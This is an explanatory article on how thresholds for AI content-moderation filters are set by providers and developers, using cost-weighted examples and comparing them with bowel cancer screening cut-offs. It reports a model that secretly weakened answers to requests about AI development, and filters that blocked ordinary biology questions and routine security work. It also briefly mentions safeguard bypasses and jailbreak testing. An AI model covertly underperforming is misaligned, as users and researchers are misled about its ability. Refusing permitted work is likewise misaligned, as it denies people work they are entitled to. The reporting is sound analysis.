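Developers therefore have to measure the error rates themselves. Microsoft recommends doing so, starting with about 50 items per category. A sample that size can reveal an obviously bad setting but is too small to estimate error rates precisely. If a filter missed 5 of 50 harmful items, its true miss rate could plausibly be about 4 to 21 percent. Testing is even more important outside the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers, because Microsoft warns that detection and false alarms may vary in other languages.

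Microsoft's severity labels make the false-alarm half of this test fairly easy, because the developer can receive a label even for content below the blocking level. The developer can run a sample of harmless requests once and count how many each of the three settings would block. The developer can also have the provider block only high-severity content, then use the labels to apply a stricter rule, such as sending medium-severity questions to a reviewer.

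### What changes when the default is off

Google's adjustable filters once blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default, and one passage in Google Cloud's documentation still describes that as the default. For recent Gemini models, the filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google attributes the new default to "the model's inherent safety" and advises developers to change it only if their application consistently requires it.

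The reasoning is sound if the model refuses enough harmful requests by itself. Suppose a provider's filter has a threshold of 1.73, the model refuses almost no harmless requests, and the filter catches 90 percent of harmful requests, whether or not the model would answer them. The filter wrongly blocks 416 harmless requests in every 10,000. For the nursing app, preventing about 9 harmful answers outweighs these wrongful blocks, so the filter is worth having only if the model would otherwise answer more than about 9 of the 100 harmful requests.

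The filter is worth having for the fiction tool only if the model would answer about 93 or more of the 100 harmful requests, whereas for the teenagers' chatbot one is enough. If the model refuses 95 of every 100, leaving the filter off is better than a threshold of 1.73 for the fiction tool and the nursing app, but worse for the teenagers' chatbot. A looser threshold could still be worthwhile for the nursing app. The case for leaving the filter off is stronger if the requests that get past the model are also hard for the filter to recognise. Google's documentation gives no refusal rates with the new default, so developers have to measure them too.

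When a provider turns a filter off by default, developers also lose information. Developers who keep Google Cloud's default don't get the scores that would help them decide whether to turn the filter on, and Google restricts access to the setting that returns scores without blocking. Choosing "block few" partly solves this, because Google then returns ratings even for the responses it lets through, but it also blocks responses it rates high.

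A change of default matters most to developers who rely on the old default without realising it. An application built on an older Gemini model may have had a provider filter that nobody at the company configured, and that filter disappears when the developer moves to a newer model. If the developer relaxed its own filter to allow for the provider's, the effect is like a permanent outage of the provider's filter, except to the extent that the new model's refusals make up for it.

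Microsoft still blocks at medium severity by default, though it seems to have loosened its rules about changing the level. According to an undated copy of its documentation on D365Hub, developers needed approval even to limit blocking to high-severity content. Microsoft says all customers can now choose any of the three levels, but only "managed" customers, generally those with a Microsoft account team, can apply for full control. In April 2026, a staff moderator on Microsoft Q&A said this access was limited to enterprise customers whose use case Microsoft had approved. A small company building the nursing app would probably not qualify.

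Some developers have trouble working out what they may change. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Rehman (2025) complained that the default filter sometimes removed phone numbers that customers had given to a bot. A Microsoft moderator recommended creating a custom filter with different severity levels and, if that failed, applying for approval. But phone numbers don't belong to any of the four harm categories, so adjusting those levels might not have helped. The moderator also wrote that the default filter still applies for most customers, which is hard to reconcile with documentation stating that every customer can change the levels.

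Developers on Azure can also vary the filter within one application. In each API call, they can name a guardrail, Microsoft's term for a set of filter controls, to replace the usual one for that call. The nursing app could use one setting for exam practice and another for a general chat page. For AI agents, Microsoft applies the agent's guardrail instead of the underlying model's. If a security team sets a strict guardrail on the model and another team gives its agent a looser one, only the looser one applies.

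### Scores for the developer's own policy

OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Amazon's newest interface leave it entirely to the developer to decide how to use their scores. A developer can ask OpenAI to return an answer along with moderation scores for both the request and the answer. According to OpenAI, the model still generates its answer normally, so a high score has no effect unless the developer's software acts on it. The developer can't use these scores to adjust the separate safety checks that OpenAI runs on its models.

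Amazon added a similar option in June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that runs individual checks at any step of an agent's work and returns scores. The developer can then block, retry, log the event or carry on. The scores run from 0 to 1. In *Example configurations, results, and scores*, AWS tells developers who want a highly restricted application to set the threshold towards the lower end, but it doesn't recommend a number or give the error rates that would help them find one.

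Only six of OpenAI's 13 moderation categories work on images. For an image without text, the other seven return a score of 0 because the classifier didn't check for those harms. A developer who treats every low score as evidence of safety would let through a hateful image that none of the six categories covers. An answer that refuses a harmful request can also trigger a flag because it discusses the harm, so a strict output threshold in the nursing app could block advice to call a helpline. If the moderation step fails, the response contains an error instead of scores, and the developer has to decide whether the software should show the answer anyway.

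OpenAI sets its flag by applying its own cut-offs to the same scores. In OpenAI's *Moderation*, an image from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which triggers the flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which doesn't. The developer of a film archive could ignore both results, while the developer of the teenagers' chatbot could block the image for its graphic-violence score.

OpenAI therefore gives developers full control of the threshold, but not the miss rates they would need to choose it well.

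### When the classifier changes and the threshold doesn't

The effect of a threshold depends on the classifier that produces the scores. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation classifier continuously and warns that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". An upgraded classifier may score the same text differently, which changes the developer's operating point even if the threshold stays the same.

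Suppose the provider of the filter in the running example releases a new classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests. The two groups' mean scores are 3.3 units apart instead of 3, but harmless requests also score half a unit higher on average. The table shows the effect on the nursing app per 10,000 requests. All figures are illustrative.

| Classifier and threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
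|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier at 1.73 | 10.2 | 416 | 924 |
| New classifier at 1.73 | 1.9 | 1,087 | 1,182 |
| New classifier at 2.23, which restores the old false-alarm rate | 5.8 | 416 | 706 |
| New classifier at 2.36, its best threshold | 7.5 | 313 | 686 |

If the developer leaves the threshold alone, the better classifier makes the application worse. The developer can get most of the benefit by raising the threshold until false alarms return to their old rate. To find that threshold, the developer only needs to run a saved set of harmless requests through the new classifier.

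An update that lowers scores is harder to notice. If the improved classifier scored harmless requests half a unit lower than the old one, rather than higher, false alarms at a threshold of 1.73 would fall from 416 to 128 and misses would rise from about 10 to 14. Users would complain less, and the developer might conclude that the update had solved a problem. The total cost would fall in this case, but the filter would let through about 40 percent more harmful requests, and a developer with a high cost ratio would want to know that.

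Named levels have the same problem. If a new version of a classifier rates content as medium that the old version rated low, a filter that blocks medium and above becomes stricter. The developer then has fewer ways to compensate than with a numerical threshold, because the next level may be much looser.

Providers handle updates differently. Google Cloud ties its adjustable filter to the model and doesn't update the filter for a model version it has already released, so a developer needs to retest only when moving to a new model. When Amazon introduced its improved filter in 2025, it left existing guardrails on the old version, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the choice of version as a way to control when to adopt new capabilities. OpenAI's usual name for its classifier, omni-moderation-latest, always refers to the current version. A developer who requests the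 dated version from September 2024 should get consistent scores for as long as OpenAI offers it, but won't benefit from improvements.

A new model can also change how much of an application's traffic gets blocked, even if the developer keeps the same filter settings. In the April 2026 thread, the Microsoft moderator told a developer struggling with false alarms that restrictions seemed a "bit higher" on GPT-5.4 models and suggested trying GPT-5.1 or 5.2. The moderator also suggested a filter at the lowest threshold to check for a regression. The higher restrictions were only one person's impression, and either stricter filtering or more cautious training could explain them. A developer who sees only that more requests are blocked may find it hard to tell which is the cause.

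When the provider updates its filter, the best threshold for the developer's own filter also changes, so the provider needs to announce each update and report how it changed the error rates.

### Writing the policy instead of choosing a threshold

Every control described so far adjusts a filter whose provider has already defined what counts as harmful. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of publicly downloadable language models that let the developer write that definition. The developer supplies a written policy with each item to be checked, and the model reasons about whether the item breaks the policy before giving a verdict.

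This could help with the paracetamol question, which no severity level could fix. The nursing app's policy could allow exam-style questions about toxic doses and flag the same questions when the writer mentions personal distress. If the college later allowed case studies of suicide, the developer could add a sentence to the policy without training a new classifier.

Other companies allow narrower changes to coverage. Microsoft lets customers of its content-safety service define their own categories, with a written definition and examples of content that does and doesn't belong. Amazon lets developers list topics for the application to refuse. These tools mostly add things to block. Microsoft describes custom categories as a complement to the standard ones, so a custom category can't exempt exam questions from the standard self-harm filter. A policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard can include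 exceptions as well as prohibitions, but it doesn't affect any filter that the model's provider also runs.

The disadvantage is that gpt-oss-safeguard gives the developer a verdict instead of a graded score. A developer who wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the policy, for example by telling the model to allow doubtful cases, and can't predict how far the operating point will move. Small changes in wording can have large effects, as they did in Hu's tests of general-purpose models. The developer could ask for a severity rating from 0 to 10, but the ratings might cluster at a few values, as general-purpose models' scores did in Bista and colleagues' tests.

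When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform the model, and that reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power. A developer with heavy traffic might therefore screen all content with a classifier that uses less computing power and send only uncertain cases to gpt-oss-safeguard.

The developer runs a downloaded copy, which doesn't change when OpenAI releases something new. But each edit to the policy can change how the filter behaves, so the developer has to test it like any other update. Running the filter on a saved set of labelled requests, both harmful and harmless, would show whether a sentence added to permit case studies has also made it miss students who are asking for themselves.

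## Provider filters that developers cannot adjust

Providers don't let ordinary developers loosen or switch off their filters against biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its filters show how a provider sets a threshold that only it can change, and how little of the result outsiders can check.

### Why a provider would keep the threshold

When developers decide how much worse it is to miss harmful content than to block harmless content, they can leave out harm to third parties, which is nearly all the harm if a miss helps someone spread a disease. The provider doesn't bear that harm either, but governments and independent testers can examine one provider's filter far more easily than thousands of developers' settings.

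Attackers can also choose which application to use. At the three developers' thresholds of 2.50, 1.73 and 0.96, the filter in the running example misses 31, 10 and 2 percent of harmful requests, or 14 percent on average. An attacker who tries all three applications will use the fiction tool, where the filter misses 31 percent, so the strict setting on the teenagers' chatbot won't protect anyone from that attacker. This matters less for everyday harms, since a teenager in distress is unlikely to search for the app with the loosest filter. Anthropic expected determined attackers when it launched Fable 5, partly because criminals can make money from cyberattacks.

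Some of the evidence is available only to the provider. Anthropic used unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics to test how well its models could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and few developers could have tested for it.

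A provider can also review all of a customer's requests together, which matters because a capable attacker can make each one look like ordinary research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

### Blocking biology on purpose

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some filters on Mythos 5 and offers it only to selected organisations. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that to be enough. At launch, it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology requests, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them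 instead.

The cost-weighted rule can justify blocking more than half of harmless biology requests. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone who could cause a catastrophe with the answer, and missing it is ten million times as bad as blocking a harmless request. With the running example's score curves, the best threshold is about −0.04, which blocks 51 percent of harmless biology requests. If a fallback makes each false alarm only a tenth as bad, the best threshold drops to −0.80 and the filter blocks 79 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure either input well, so the decision depends largely on the provider's judgement of how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

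Anthropic reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average covers all users, including programmers and lawyers who never asked about biology. If 3 percent of sessions concerned biology and the filters acted in every one of them, the average could still be below 5 percent. A biologist therefore can't use it to estimate how often the filters will interrupt their work.

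### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Part of the reason is the cost-weighted rule, since a few requests that look harmless are not. The margin also protects against attackers who find a small gap in the filter, because the answer they get is usually harmless.

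In the running example, if attackers can lower the score of every harmful request by one unit, misses at a threshold of 1.73 rise from 10 to 39 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.73 keeps misses at 10 percent even under attack, but the filter then blocks about 2,300 harmless requests in every 10,000 instead of 416, whether or not anyone is attacking.

In July, Anthropic published examples of what its cybersecurity filter should block on Fable 5. Many are dual use, meaning both attackers and defenders need them.

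| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
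| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, training courses | Allow, with some false alarms |

A better classifier would not solve the problem in the high-risk category. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, may send exactly the same request as a criminal. The tester has permission, but the filter can't detect that from the text.

The US government also influenced the margin. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

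Anthropic considered the reported technique low-risk, saying it had only allowed routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

### What an 85 percent reduction can mean

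The retrained biology filter that Anthropic introduced in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. That drop could have come from raising the old filter's threshold, which moves it along its ROC curve, or from a classifier with a better curve. The table applies both methods to the illustrative biology filter with a threshold of −0.04.

| Filter | Harmless biology requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
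|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 0.1% |
| Same classifier, threshold raised to 1.43 | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Better classifier, with mean scores 4.46 apart instead of 3 | 7.7% | 0.1% |

Both new filters cut fallbacks by 85 percent, so users would notice no difference between them. But the one with the raised threshold misses nearly 50 times as many harmful requests as the original filter.

A provider can also change the definition of harm, as Anthropic did in August when it rewrote the filter's rules. Anthropic says the filter's boundary moved and the classifier got better at subtle distinctions, so the reduction probably has several causes. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting more harmful requests through.

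The definition also affects what counts as an error. Anthropic calls a block a false positive only if the content is outside the filter's scope. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still in scope, so when the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question, Anthropic counts the block as correct. The nursing student's question about paracetamol is a borderline case, because the August update was meant to allow educational questions but not toxicology.

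The figures for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a new policy that lets users look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Allowing a task that the filter used to block on purpose changes the filter's coverage but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

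The same announcement uses the 60 percent figure for interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and interventions include correct blocks. The biology figure referred to all biology fallbacks in August, but to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported both percentages as reductions in interventions. Each percentage could be accurate under both descriptions if almost every intervention was a false alarm. This is plausible when harmful requests are rare, but Anthropic has not published the data needed to confirm it.

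In Fable 5.1's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it set a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the filter now covers less and may also be more accurate.

To show which change was responsible, Anthropic would have to run the old and new filters on the same labelled requests and publish both error rates under one definition. Its published evidence on harmful requests that get past the filters comes mostly from simulated attacks. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers) in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress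 towards one in a short test.

Tests like these are more informative than an average miss rate when attackers are persistent. But they covered cybersecurity at launch, so they can't show how the biology filter's misses changed when it became looser. Anthropic has a reason not to publish miss rates by topic, because attackers could look for the weakest topic. A single overall rate for each version would help attackers much less.

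### What security researchers and biologists objected to

The day after the launch, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the weaker model answered. The question went through normally a day later, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) reports that security researchers complained that the filters stopped them from having the model read a blog post or review code. Both tasks are ordinary parts of defending a system.

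Nearly 150 security leaders then signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the two models. According to CyberScoop, they also criticised the filters, calling them "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

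The signatories pointed out that other companies' models, including Chinese ones, could do what the Amazon report described. They were addressing the government, but their argument also counts against a strict filter. When a filter misses a harmful request, the only harm it adds is what the attacker could not have done with another tool, so blocking an answer that a rival model would give prevents very little harm. Anthropic partly accepts this. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and regards those that are easier to find as low-risk. The best threshold for a provider therefore depends on its competitors' models and should become looser as they catch up.

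Scientists complained that the filters kept the best model away from useful research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. Neyshabur mocked a model that would refuse to help with cancer research and argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

Anthropic conceded in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for launching with the broad filter, because a biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 gets the same answer as if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, and everyone else gains. The argument weakens the longer the broad filter stays, because the alternative is then a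 better filter rather than a delay. In late August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's system card disclosed another restriction on page 13 of 319. If answering a request appeared to help someone develop a frontier language model, Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

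AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading model without being told. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research while hampering everyone else's. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), but wanted the whole category removed.

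Hiding a filter makes it harder for attackers to learn what sets it off, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from finding false alarms. A user who sees a fallback notice can complain that the request was harmless, while one whose answer is weakened without notice will probably conclude that the model is bad at the task. A researcher who tests the model on affected tasks would publish scores that are too low.

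The provider also has a weaker case for deciding this restriction alone. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects outsiders. According to Anthropic's documentation, the language-model category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic argued that the restriction avoids speeding up the companies most willing to break those terms. That may be true, but the provider also benefits commercially from a strict threshold, so outsiders have less reason to trust its view of how harmful it would be to miss such a request.

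### What is left for the developer to decide

Anthropic's API returns a refusal by default, but developers can turn on fallbacks, which send a refused request to another model. They can let Anthropic choose that model or list up to three from those Anthropic permits. Developers can also have their own software resend the request to another model. Some refusals are final because Anthropic recommends no fallback for the category, as with requests for the model's private reasoning.

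None of these options changes which requests the filter flags. But if a weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the harm from errors on the nursing app at a threshold of 1.73 drops from 924 units to about 550. A developer whose users need the stronger model's ability might still prefer a refusal, so that nobody mistakes the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's.

After one flag, the API may send the conversation to the weaker fallback model for about an hour, so a single false alarm can affect several later questions. If that model is overloaded, the user gets a refusal instead. A refusal doesn't count as an error, so developers who monitor only errors won't notice it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells developers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome.

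Developers pay for some of these refusals. When Anthropic refuses a request before producing any output, it charges for the request if the category is biology, frontier model development or private reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. It does this to deter large-scale attempts to get around the filters, and it chose the categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. Anthropic therefore tracks false positives by category, although it doesn't publish the counts. A low volume doesn't necessarily mean the filter is accurate, because a category that few people trigger will produce few false positives even if most of its flags are wrong.

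### Looser filters for vetted users

Anthropic offers looser filters through two programmes. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Successful applicants can use a Mythos model, which is the Fable model with more permissive filters for their field. The life sciences programme loosens only the biology restrictions.

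The programmes provide details of who is asking and for what purpose, which the filter can't get from a request. If vetting lowered the share of harmful requests from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the best threshold at a cost ratio of 50 would rise from 1.73 to 2.50, and false alarms would fall from 416 to about 62 per 10,000 requests.

Access has widened slowly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the current version, invites applications from both fields. Vetted users get a looser filter, but Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

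Defenders can also benefit without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes putting Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a particular result, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic considers this much less risky because a malicious user can't steer the model through an open conversation.

### When one user's requests count against everyone

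OpenAI also runs biology and cybersecurity checks that developers can't turn off. Anthropic's filters mostly act on one request at a time, while OpenAI's can also act on a pattern of requests and remove access to the model. How many people lose access depends on whether the developer tells OpenAI which requests come from the same person.

A safety identifier is a fixed code for each end user that the developer sends to OpenAI. It can be a scrambled version of the user's email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the address itself. In its guidance on biology, OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a developer doesn't use them and suspicious activity passes certain limits, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the developer's entire organisation. With identifiers, it may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human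 review.

The difference could be large for a popular application. Suppose an app has 50,000 users who each send 20 harmless requests a month, and a check wrongly flags one request in 10,000. The organisation would collect about 100 false flags a month, while a typical user would collect none. If OpenAI's limit were a fixed number of flags, a large application without identifiers could reach it through false alarms alone. With identifiers, a user who collected ten flags would stand out. OpenAI doesn't publish its limits or explain whether they rise with an organisation's traffic, so a developer can't calculate the risk.

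OpenAI has its own exceptions for vetted users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme approves a particular person or service for a particular project, model and product, so the approval doesn't carry over to others. It also has a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences.

Identifiers protect an application's other users, but they can make a mistake much worse for the person it affects. A cybersecurity suspension is temporary, and a developer can ask OpenAI to end it early. For biology, OpenAI completely blocks an identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and OpenAI currently has no way to unblock one. It also expects the developer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. If the nursing app used OpenAI's models and the check mistook a student's toxicology revision for a violation, the developer would have to keep that student out even if the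 college could vouch for them.

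## Who sets the cut-off in medical screening

Anthropic and OpenAI set the thresholds of their strictest filters themselves and publish few of the error rates. Public disease-screening programmes also choose thresholds, but they publish the cut-off, the estimates behind it and often the results. Bowel cancer screening is a close parallel to moderation because the test gives a number, and someone has to decide how high that number must be before a patient goes to hospital.

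In England, the National Health Service (NHS) posts a bowel cancer screening kit every two years to people aged 50 to 74. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in a stool sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g). If the result reaches the cut-off, the programme offers a colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps, which are growths that may turn into cancer. A false alarm can lead to an unpleasant procedure with a small risk of injury, while a missed cancer can be fatal. A lower cut-off is stricter, as it is for a moderation filter.

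### The manufacturer's cut-off and the programme's

The manufacturer of one widely used faecal blood test recommended a cut-off of 100 nanograms per millilitre, or roughly 20 µg/g. *Cutoff value determines the performance of a semi-quantitative immunochemical faecal occult blood* (van Rossum, van Rijn and colleagues, 2009) reports on a Dutch trial with 6,157 participants. Everyone who reached half the recommended level was offered a colonoscopy, which let the researchers compare the recommended cut-off with higher and lower ones.

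At half the recommended cut-off, 428 colonoscopies found 28 cancers. At the recommended cut-off, 280 colonoscopies would have found 24 cancers, and at twice that cut-off, 198 would have found the same 24. But doubling the recommended cut-off would have missed 32 more people with advanced adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancer.

The trial could not determine the right cut-off. Van Rossum and colleagues expected policy makers to choose it by "a largely arbitrary balance" between missed cancers and the resources needed to find them. They also noted that the kit came from Japan, where bowel cancer was less common than in Europe, so the best cut-off for Europe might be different.

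European programmes have chosen very different cut-offs. According to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* (2026), the Czech Republic uses 15 µg/g, Denmark 20, France 30 and England 120. Even tests with the same cut-off may not be identical, since Czech laboratories use several makes of analyser. A national quality check compares the Czech laboratories, and about 88 percent of them took part in the first round.

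### England moves from 120 to 80

In the UK, an independent expert committee recommends a screening policy and ministers decide whether to adopt it. *Bowel screening to start at 50*, a government press release, describes one such decision. According to the charity Bowel Cancer UK, each of the four nations decides separately, based on its resources and staff.

The UK National Screening Committee's *Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018* (2018) records its recommendation that the stool test have an adjustable threshold, which would fall to 20 µg/g when enough colonoscopies were available. The members present included doctors, a nurse, a health economist and three patient and public representatives. Their briefing paper, *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), summarises 36 responses to a three-month public consultation. Some respondents questioned whether a model was a good enough basis for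 policy, and whether cost-effectiveness should decide the matter at all.

The committee still regards a cut-off of 20 as optimal, according to Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation of bowel cancer screening*, but no UK nation has reached it. Scotland has always used 80, Wales has lowered its cut-off to 80, and Northern Ireland uses 120. England is moving from 120 to 80 in stages and should finish by March 2028, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026).

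The UK health department commissioned a University of Sheffield team to estimate the effects of each possible cut-off in England. The table shows results from *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (Whyte and Sun, 2025). The last column shows annual bowel cancer deaths once the programme has run at that cut-off for decades, and the other columns show figures for a single year early on.

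| Cut-off (µg/g) | Positive tests | People examined | Cancers found | High-risk polyps found | Bleeds and perforations | Deaths a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,600 | 78,500 | 6,292 | 7,499 | 133 | 15,663 |
| 80 | 139,600 | 106,900 | 6,955 | 9,516 | 182 | 14,796 |
| 40 | 232,700 | 178,100 | 10,763 | 21,141 | 303 | 13,320 |
| 20 | 393,700 | 301,400 | 12,088 | 28,369 | 511 | 11,956 |

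Lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 produces 36 percent more positive tests and finds 663 more cancers a year at first. At 120, the programme finds one cancer for about every 12 people it examines. Among the extra people it examines at 80, it finds only one for every 43, although it also finds about 2,000 more high-risk polyps. The average yield therefore makes a lower cut-off look more productive than it is.

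The estimate of 663 rests on very little data. The English programme examines only people above 120 µg/g, so its records can't show how many cancers a lower cut-off would find. Whyte and Sun relied on a 2014 pilot that followed up people with lower results. The pilot found 36 cancers in people at or above 150 µg/g, 40 at or above 100 and 44 at or above 60. Whyte and Sun interpolated between these figures to estimate 38 cancers at a cut-off of 120 and 42 at 80, then scaled up the difference of four to the whole of England.

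The lower rows have the same weakness. As the cut-off fell from 60 to 40, the number of cancers in the pilot rose from 44 to 65, so the model predicts one extra cancer for every 13 people examined in that range. That is a much better yield than lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 gives. If more blood means a higher risk of cancer, each reduction should find fewer cancers per person examined than the one before. The odd result is probably due to chance, and Whyte and Sun would like an English study that follows up people below the current cut-off.

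The NHS has since tried the lower cut-off at eight screening services, which found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps, according to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers with more sensitive*. This confirms that people with test results between 80 and 120 have cancers worth finding, but the announcement doesn't give the number of extra colonoscopies, so it can't be used to confirm the yield per colonoscopy.

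The number of cancers found is also a poor measure of a cut-off. In the model's long-run results, screening finds about 3,700 cancers a year at a cut-off of either 120 or 20, because the lower cut-off leads to the removal of many polyps before they become cancer. But deaths are 24 percent lower at 20.

### Why the number of colonoscopies affects the cut-off

*Optimising Bowel Cancer Screening*, an earlier Sheffield report (Whyte, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), looked for the most cost-effective programme at several levels of capacity. It valued a year of life in good health at £20,000.

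| Colonoscopies available a year | Ages screened | How often | Best cut-off (µg/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 51–65 | Every 2 years | 161 |
| 70,000 | 50–70 | Every 2 years | 153 |
| 90,000 | 50–74 | Every 2 years | 124 |
| No limit | 50–74 | Every year | 20 |

When hospitals are full, an unnecessary colonoscopy takes a place from someone who may have cancer. This makes a false alarm more harmful, so the best cut-off under the cost-weighted rule is higher. The same hospitals examine people with symptoms, and under official guidance, doctors should refer these patients at just 10 µg/g. A result of 50 µg/g therefore leads to a referral for a patient who saw a doctor about symptoms, but not for someone who returned a screening kit. The lower cut-off for patients with symptoms makes sense because they are more likely to have cancer.

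Capacity also affects choices other than the cut-off, such as how often to test, and modellers disagree about whether less frequent testing with a lower cut-off makes better use of it. In an Irish model, *Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints*, testing people aged 60 to 72 every four years at a cut-off of 10 prevented 15 percent more deaths and needed 6 percent fewer colonoscopies than a strategy with a cut-off of 40. The Sheffield team reached the opposite conclusion for England in *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening*, where less frequent testing with a lower cut-off was less cost-effective. The Irish model assumes that everyone attends every time, which no real programme achieves.

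The UK committee names a cut-off of 20 as the goal while England adopts 80, which shows the effect of the shortage. On the Sheffield figures, the difference is about 2,800 deaths a year in the long run. A moderation team that raised its threshold because it had too few reviewers could also publish the threshold it would prefer.

### The Dutch change of 2014

The Netherlands changed its cut-off much faster. Its national programme began in 2014 at 15 µg/g, after years of pilot studies. More people took part than expected from the pilots, and more of them tested positive, but a smaller share of those who tested positive had cancer or advanced adenomas. Referrals exceeded the colonoscopies hospitals could provide, and the government raised the cut-off to 47 µg/g halfway through the year.

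The Dutch could react quickly because a national information system recorded test results, colonoscopies and diagnoses as they came in. Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017) report in *Real-Time Monitoring of Results During First Year of Dutch Colorectal Cancer Screening* that after the change, 6.7 percent of tests were positive, and 49.1 percent of the people examined had cancer or an advanced adenoma. An Austrian study, *Evaluation of the “Burgenland PREvention trial of colorectal cancer Disease with ImmunologiCal Testing”*, reports that a simulation had predicted that a higher cut-off would prevent a similar number of deaths.

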